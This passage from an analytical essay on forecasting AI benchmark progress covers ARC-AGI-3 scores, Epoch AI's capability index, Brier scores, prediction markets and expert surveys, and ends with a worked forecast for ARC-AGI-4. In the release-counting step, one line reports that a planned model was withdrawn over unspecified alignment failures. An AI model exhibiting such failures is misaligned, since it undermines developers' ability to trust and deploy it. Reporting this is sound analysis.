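Extrapolating scores over time is crude, because models don't improve merely by being released later. Earlier researchers extrapolated over the amount of computation used in training instead. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves to smaller models and tested them on models with ten times the training compute. The forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the errors on individual tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has many games but only one kind of challenge, so errors in forecasting its scores should be closer to 18 points than to 6.

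Owen also found that forecasting is hardest before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, repeat this warning and add another reason to distrust forecasts from compute. They estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. The estimate depends on how much models gain from extra compute, which the study could measure in only three model families, and the plausible range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. Forecasting from compute therefore also requires guessing how fast methods will improve. On ARC-AGI-1, reasoning mattered far more than model size, so a forecast from compute would have depended almost entirely on that guess.

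*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used public models from many developers instead of new training runs. It showed that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences in the models' benchmark scores. Within a family of models, those factors rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers then used the factors to predict harder abilities. Some abilities that earlier work had called emergent followed smooth S-curves, and scores on simple tests predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

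In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues used a similar two-step method to forecast future scores. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. For the beginning of 2026, they forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the best agents and 54% for agents built with little work on the software around the model.

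The 87% forecast was slightly too high. The best score that OpenAI cited in February 2026 was 80.9%. By June the best score was 93.9%, so the forecast was early by less than six months. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from longer reasoning. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as little effort.

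Researchers can also predict one benchmark directly from another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this for 34 models released up to March 2026, with scores in percent:

GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4

The typical error is 8.2 points. Guessing the average GPQA score every time would give a typical error of about 12 points, so the coding score helps only moderately. The 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 16.2 points. For a model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicts 88% on GPQA Diamond, with an interval from 72% to 104%, although the maximum possible score is 100%.

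The paper then tests the formula, unchanged, on five models released in April. This is the right kind of test, because those scores didn't exist when the formula was fixed. Opus 4.7 scored 2.9 points above the formula's prediction, well within the usual error. But five models from the month after the cutoff, on two benchmarks close to saturation, are weak evidence about a new benchmark on which every model fails.

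### Epoch AI's capability index

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaced pairs of benchmarks with a single scale for all of them. Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 scores 12% and one with a capability of 160 scores 88%. If a is 1 instead, the same two models score almost 0% and almost 100%. The curve is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

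The scale works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If one model has scores on an easy test and a medium test, and another on the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test allow all three to be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the values of a, C and D that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Only differences in capability affect the formula, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. They fixed both by setting the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0 and its steepness to 1.

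The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute. Even so, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues compared the scale with an outside measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and 62% for the median single benchmark. This is good evidence that the scale measures more than any one test does. However, the held-out models were chosen at random rather than for being newer, so the check provides little evidence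 about forecasting.

Ho and colleagues tested that more directly by rerunning the forecast from September 2024, a date they chose as a worst case. Reasoning models arrived just then, so the line underestimated progress over the following year, but only slightly, which is encouraging for a worst case.

Their late 2025 forecast has also held up well so far. Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, 0.55 a year is about 13 points. At that pace, scores would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 161 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scores 162.5.

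Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Extending the trend gives 170 points for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record model.

### From the index to an ARC-AGI-3 score

The index is fairly easy to forecast, but a forecaster still has to convert it into an ARC-AGI-3 score. The next table shows each model's index value and its score with the Standard harness.

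| Model | Capability index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 0.37% |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.25% |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 0.26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| Fable 5 | 162.5 | about 20% |

The index gives some information about scores. No model below 157 scored 1% or more, and every model above 161 scored at least 7.8%. Within those groups, it hardly helps predict scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 differ by half a point on the index, far less than the uncertainty in either figure, but their scores differ by 22 percentage points. Fable 5 has the highest index but not the highest score. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, although their index values were nearly identical, at about 150.

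The curve for ARC-AGI-3 is much steeper than those for ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the log-odds of the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.2 per index point, compared with about 0.27 for ARC-AGI-2 (from Grok 4 to Opus 5) and about 0.12 for GPQA Diamond (from GPT-4 to Grok 4). These are rough estimates because each is based on only two models. The compounding of levels described earlier helps explain the difference.

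On such a steep curve, small errors in the index produce large errors in the score. At 1.2 units per point, a model needs to gain only 3.4 index points to go from 7.8% to 85%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly 6 points wide, so the uncertainty about this one model covers nearly all of that increase.

A forecaster could have tried this method anyway on 1 September. The index trend predicted 165.3 for 3 September, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Combining that trend with the curve through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives an ARC-AGI-3 score of 94%, with a range from 21% to over 99.9%. Both of Astra's scores fall inside that range, but it covers most possible scores. The central forecast is much higher than the 42% from the dates alone because GPT-5.6 Sol was about two points below the index trend when it came out, and the method assumes that the next record model will return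 to the trend.

### Why a new benchmark doesn't fit the scale

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the index was even less useful, because scores that are all close to zero can't separate difficulty from steepness. For instance, a model with an index of 156 and a score of 0.4% fits both of these descriptions equally well:

| Steepness a | Difficulty D | Time until 85%, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174.4 | 21 months |
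| 1.5 | 159.7 | 4 months |

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they all score near zero. In March, GPT-5.4 even scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite having a higher index.

A natural solution would have been to assume the same steepness as for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. With that steepness, GPT-5.5's 0.43% and the index trend, a forecaster in the spring would have predicted 2% to 3% for September. Ho and colleagues noticed a bias in the same direction in their own results. They think the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

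The formula also assumes that a single number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues know isn't true. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicts and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second factor behind benchmark scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

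This problem is worse when a benchmark's designers keep the tasks on which models do worse than their general ability suggests, because the benchmark then measures the weakness that the single number leaves out. After the launch, developers can work on that weakness. A model trained on similar games, as Opus 5 may have been, can improve a great deal on ARC-AGI-3 without improving much on the dozens of other tests in the index.

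The summer of 2026 looks like an example of this. No model set a new record on the index between 9 June and Epoch AI's cutoff of 1 September, but the published ARC-AGI-3 record rose from 1.5% to 30.2% over the same period.

Ho and colleagues suggest that their scale could help forecast benchmarks with few results, but that directly extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better when models' skills differ a lot. This was good advice for ARC-AGI-3 from June onwards, but before then neither method had any data to use.

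### When the pace itself changes

Both methods extend a past rate of progress, so their forecasts will be wrong if the rate changes. In the formula for the index, log-odds rise by a × g a year, where g is the yearly gain in capability. If g doubles, the benchmark's log-odds rise twice as fast and the remaining time halves.

The rate of progress has changed before. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best models and found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 90% increase from the same month. Epoch AI's newer trend starts in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, and shows them improving more than twice as fast as models that don't reason. The acceleration is well supported, but its date and cause depend on how analysts group the models. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration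 in four measures, including the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, and found it in the index and some of the others.

Forecasters can easily see a change of pace that isn't there. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which the pace of progress doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no change, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

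For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

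The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its values aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that share very uncertain.

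Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

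Public scores show the change less clearly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ARC Prize's leaderboard ranks models that customers can use, so if the fastest progress is in models that Anthropic hasn't released, it will show up late in ARC-AGI scores there.

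It's also only one company. If the whole public frontier sped up by the same factor, the index would rise by about 27 points a year instead of 14. A benchmark that needs models 10 points better than today's would then be four and a half months away (three to six across the 95% interval) instead of eight and a half.

For a newly launched benchmark, the steepness of the score curve is a larger source of uncertainty than the pace of progress. In the example of the model at 0.4%, progress at 1.9 times the old pace shortens the time to reach 85% from 21 months to 11 if the curve is shallow, and from four months to two if it is steep. Even with the right pace, a forecast that assumes the wrong steepness is off by a factor of five.

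## How well people predicted ARC-AGI and other benchmarks

Score curves and capability indexes need past results, and a new benchmark has almost none. Until results arrive, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, surveys or betting markets. Most of these judgement-based forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021 have been too low, some by a huge margin. But someone who always bet on faster progress would have lost money on ARC-AGI in 2025.

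### How to score a probability

One event can't show whether a forecast of "80% likely" was right, but the Brier score measures how far off it was. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% therefore scores

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

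Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Because the score squares each error, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, answering 80% scores 0.16 on average, while answering 100% scores 0.20.

Many predictions about AI are too vague to score. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that he was "pretty skeptical" of an LLM reaching 80% on ARC-AGI within a year, and six months later the o3 preview scored 87.5% at its expensive setting. Chollet's Brier score would be 0.90 if he meant a 5% chance and 0.42 if he meant 35%.

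### "The longer it takes, the longer it takes"

In the same interview, Mike Knoop said he expected ARC to take years to solve. He based this on a line from a statistician at Zapier, the software company Knoop co-founded: "the longer it takes, the longer it takes."

Knoop called this his prior, meaning what he believed before seeing any specific evidence. He gave no numbers, but there is a simple way to get some. Assume that today is equally likely to be any point in the benchmark's lifetime. If the benchmark has already lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

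P = T / (T + t)

With this formula, the median forecast is always that a benchmark will remain unsolved for another period equal to its current age. ARC was about 4.6 years old in June 2024, so the median date for solving it was early 2029. The chance of a solution within six months was 0.5/(4.6 + 0.5), or about 10%.

The longer a benchmark goes unsolved, the more confident a forecaster using the rule becomes that it will stay unsolved. On 17 September 2024, when ARC Prize published a post called "ARC Prize Survives 3 Months", the rule gave only a 5% chance of a solution in the next three months. The o3 result came out on 20 December, just over three months later.

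One failure doesn't refute the rule, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The bigger problem is that the rule uses only the benchmark's age, including the years before language models could seriously attempt the tasks. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 raises the six-month chance from 10% to 29%. The rule also ignores news about methods, such as OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model, the o1 preview, only days before the September post.

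In Knoop's defence, he was mainly discussing a contest with a tight limit on computing power. He didn't expect anyone to win its $500,000 grand prize in 2024, and nobody did. The o3 preview passed 85% outside the contest, at very high cost.

Patel instead compared ARC with other benchmarks, where scores had risen slowly and then quickly approached 100%, and asked why ARC would be different. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a 2024 essay by a self-described sceptic of short AI timelines, called this "reference class tennis". Sceptics thought ARC was different from those benchmarks because models had not yet beaten it. Patel's comparison produced the better forecast, although he was wrong to think that image training might make the difference.

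### Expectations for ARC-AGI-3

Even a benchmark's designers can mispredict how models will do on it. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI, even once models could win the games, but GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level. ARC Prize still thinks brute-force systems will be less efficient than people, so its mistake was to assume that frontier models would win in the same way as those systems.

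Alberto, who had extrapolated from the July 2026 scores that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year, thought that reaching 50% would take a better harness rather than more intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly in planning, and this was a good diagnosis, since the VISTA harness took the same model to 99.0% on the public games. But a more capable model was also enough, as Astra passed 50% with the Standard harness.

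### Bets on ARC-AGI

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts. Its question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024) opened in July 2024 and had a median forecast of July 2026. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a result by 27 June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day o3 was announced and about 18 months before the median date. However, only four people had taken part. A nearly identical Metaculus question with 11 forecasters, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, at one point had a median of July 2025.

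People on Manifold bet with play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in mid-December 2024, with 202 traders. This forecast was too high. In March 2025 the contest moved to the much harder ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry that year scored 24%.

The Manifold market's rules were meant to allow for changes by setting the bar at 85% on the private set of Chollet's corpus. They didn't specify what would happen if the organisers replaced that set, and one trader complained about this. o3's score didn't count on Manifold because ARC Prize had tested the model on the semi-private tasks, but the same score settled the Metaculus question, which also asked about 85% on ARC.

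The 2025 contest became easier to forecast as its deadline approached. In August 2025, the 124 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) expected a top public score of 24% at the end of the month and gave less than a 9% chance of anything above 30%. By September, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* had fallen to 8%.

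The next year's market was less accurate. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% in June 2026, and in December Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%. The title was ambiguous because by then ARC-AGI-3 also had a grand prize, which remains unclaimed. The market's background text describes the ARC-AGI-2 prize, so the table below counts the prize as claimed.

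| Event | Forecast made | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 within six months ("longer it takes" rule) | June 2024 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by 27 June 2025 | 2024 | 25% | yes | 0.56 |
| Grand prize claimed by end of 2025 | December 2024 | 49% | no | 0.24 |
| Grand prize claimed before January 2026 | September 2025 | 8% | no | 0.01 |
| Grand prize claimed before January 2027 | June 2026 | 45% | yes | 0.30 |

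The three Manifold forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 8% forecast, which traders made when the contest was almost over. The two longer-range markets did about as well as always answering 50%. Three forecasts are a tiny sample, but they give no reason to prefer an ARC market with a few dozen traders to your own careful forecast.

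### Mathematics benchmarks beat almost every forecast

The best-known early forecasting error was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best model then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. In log-odds, models improved about four times as much as expected. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but by less, and slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them.

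The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 tournament on existential risks. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

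The institute now surveys a panel of 339 AI experts, along with superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that might take a PhD student several days. The median expert expected models to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Across the panel's questions, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts.

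The 94% figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, included his own forecasts as a member of the panel. In August 2025, he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but 62 points below the score models reached three months before that deadline. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had scored 53% a year earlier.

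Todd did better on METR's time horizon. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd's prediction of six hours seemed on track in October.

Across all the forecasts he reviewed, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, a forecaster should have expected it within six to 18 months.

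The largest errors were about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and making new discoveries.

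Experts may still be too cautious. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's experts expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. If Todd's forecast of six hours at the end of 2026 is right, models will be most of the way to eight hours about three years before 2030.

### A survey that got 2025 nearly right

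Not every group of forecasters underestimated how fast scores would rise. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the publication AI Digest, and Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
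| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Their forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. The 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* were also close, predicting 42.4%. The survey's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

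These respondents weren't typical. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only about a year ahead, while the expert panel was forecasting almost five. They may have done well partly because they expected fast progress and progress that year was fast. Within the survey, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

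Respondents overestimated how quickly scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise. They argued that reasoning models suited coding tasks, that companies were optimising for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers all these arguments sound and isn't sure why the score fell short of the forecast. The forecast was wrong mainly about timing, since the record had passed 88% by June 2026.

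### Why forecasters missed

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He thought about scores in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 4% looked trivial. In log-odds, that rise is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

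Anchoring on the current score added to the errors. AI Digest updated its reference scores for o3 several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who forecast slow progress on SWE-bench Verified had started from the old score of 55%. The crowd's overall forecast was still too high, so anchoring can't explain every error.

New methods are harder to allow for. Google's Minerva, which scored 50% on MATH in 2022, had trained on large amounts of mathematical text and wrote out its working before answering. A forecaster in 2021 who extended the scores of models that answered directly would have missed this, much as Knoop's rule missed reasoning models. Forecasters can widen their range to allow for a new method even though they can't predict the particular invention.

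Predicting a published score also means predicting what people will publish. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking might invite scrutiny. They underestimated the result by 20 points. On ARC-AGI, a forecaster has to predict which harness and tasks ARC Prize will use.

The misses in Todd's review all come from one 18-month period and mostly share one cause, the faster trend, so they represent far fewer independent errors than their number suggests. They don't show that every forecast should be faster. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, was too fast overall. By one estimate that Todd cites, events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described.

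### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make these forecasts too. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional human forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question in the latest round. This is effectively a tie, because if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

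A year earlier, the bots were much further behind. They trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three rounds, after which Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging". By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. A forecaster who extended the first four results would have expected the bots to stay far behind, and could have made the same mistake with ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026.

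People underestimated this progress too. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, but AI finished almost level with them in the spring round, which had already begun. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, another forecasting test, by 2028. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically level with that score.

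The ForecastBench result is the weaker of the two because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus. They had such leads in most rounds up to mid-2025, but not in the 2026 rounds, where both sides answered the same questions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

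A forecaster's choice of bots matters a great deal. In Metaculus's summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so including the weaker bots in the average erased almost all of the progress since 2024. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every bot.

A question about next year's ARC-AGI score has a clear answer and a deadline, like the questions in these contests, so a good AI forecaster is worth consulting. It may be less reliable on a conditional question, such as how high scores would go if ARC Prize changed its harness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that researchers still think the best superforecasters are better at such questions.

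## A worked forecast for ARC-AGI-4

ARC-AGI-4 has no scores yet, so a forecast has to rely on the record of earlier versions, the pace of new models and the little that ARC Prize has said about the design. The five steps below turn these into probabilities. The results are illustrative, and readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

### What ARC Prize has said

ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Versions 2 and 3 came out on 24 and 25 March, so late March would fit the pattern. According to Faisal, the organisers want to test the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

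ARC Prize's comments on the 2026 results help explain what it means by invention. It says frontier AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has formalised it, and gives as examples OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, done with Claude. ARC Prize thinks these proofs used the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests (finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration). Presumably ARC-AGI-4 will test something the proofs didn't need, such as coming up with the problem.

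In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Open-ended innovation means producing worthwhile new things without a fixed goal. ARC Prize still states on its website that ["only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery"], and gives this as its reason for building new benchmarks.

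None of these statements describes a task or a scoring rule. The best clue is ARC Prize's job advert for a *Game Platform Engineering Lead*, who would run the ARC-AGI-3 game engine and help lay "the game and environment foundations for ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5". This suggests that version 4 will also be interactive. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by outsiders Case and Danger, already includes a design sketch for a system that would attempt version 4.

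### Step 1: Write the resolution rule

The rule has to settle in advance everything that made ARC-AGI-3 scores ambiguous. A workable version is:

*Within 6, 12 or 24 months of ARC-AGI-4's public launch, ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 85% for an AI model on the hidden tasks it uses to test frontier models. The score comes from a single run that costs less than $50,000, with any harness that ARC Prize uses for its official leaderboard, under the scoring rules in force on the day of publication.*

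This rule is lenient because it allows any official harness. Someone who cares more about comparing companies could require the Standard harness or its successor, and expect a later date. All of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 would have fallen within the $50,000 limit. A limit based on human costs would be far stricter, since ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game.

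I included the clause about scoring rules because ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 three weeks after launch. The question should resolve as void if ARC-AGI-4 hasn't launched by the end of 2027, or if its scores don't run from 0% to 100%, which is a real possibility for a test of invention.

### Step 2: Start from the earlier versions

On the lenient readings given earlier, models took about 61 months to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, 13 months on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.3 months on ARC-AGI-3. These times differ by large factors, so a geometric mean suits them better than an ordinary average, which the 61 months would dominate:

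(61 × 13 × 5.3)^(1/3) ≈ 16 months

Each version took on average 0.29 times as long as the one before, so if the trend continues, the next would take only about a month and a half. But the trend disappears if ARC-AGI-1 is timed from the June 2024 prize, and the geometric mean of the times is then 7.6 months.

To get probabilities from the 16 months, a forecaster can assume that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve:

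P(85% within t months) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / s)

Here m is the median time, 16 months, and s is the standard deviation of the three logarithms, 1.24. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The results are 21% for 6 months, 41% for 12 and 63% for 24.

Using the times since the 2024 prize instead gives 31%, 83% and 99%. Three cases are too few to justify 99% confidence, so the wider estimate is a safer starting point. The next step is to adjust it for the recent pace.

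### Step 3: Count the releases

If each new flagship has a chance p of substantially advancing the record, and the releases are independent, the chance that at least one of n releases does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Counting Fable 5's approximate score, ten flagships received ARC-AGI-3 scores in the eight months after launch, or close to four a quarter. About a third of them gained at least 10 percentage points. If four flagships are scored in a quarter and each has a one-in-three chance of such a gain, the chance of at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%.

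A looser count gives many more releases, seven in about two months. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* lists three in October: Gemini 4 Argon, its successor Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zvi's *AI #190* adds Meta's Muse Wonder, released the same week as Argon, and his *AI #195* adds Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November. Only three of the seven appear in the December ARC-AGI-3 results that Faisal reports. Since the estimate of p comes from models that ARC Prize tested, n should count only those too. Developers can also withdraw planned flagships, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Zvi's *AI #188*.

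The 80% estimate is too high because it assumes that releases are independent. For example, the companies might have a method that works in half of all quarters, when each release has a 60% chance of a large gain, and no such method in the other half, when the chance is 6%. The average chance per release is still about a third, but the chance of at least one large gain in a quarter falls from 80% to 60%.

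One large gain wouldn't take a benchmark from near zero to 85% anyway. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness record had risen by at least 10 points twice when Astra passed 85% with the Provider Adapter harness. A further large gain brought the Standard record to 81.2%. Three large gains is therefore a reasonable requirement for the lenient rule. The chance of at least three is

1 − [(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + (n(n − 1)/2)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²]

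The terms in brackets are the chances of exactly zero, one and two large gains. The table assumes four releases a quarter.

| Chance of a large gain per release | 6 months (8 releases) | 12 months (16 releases) | 24 months (32 releases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 53% | 94% | over 99% |
| 1/6 | 13% | 51% | 92% |
| 1/12 | 2% | 14% | 51% |

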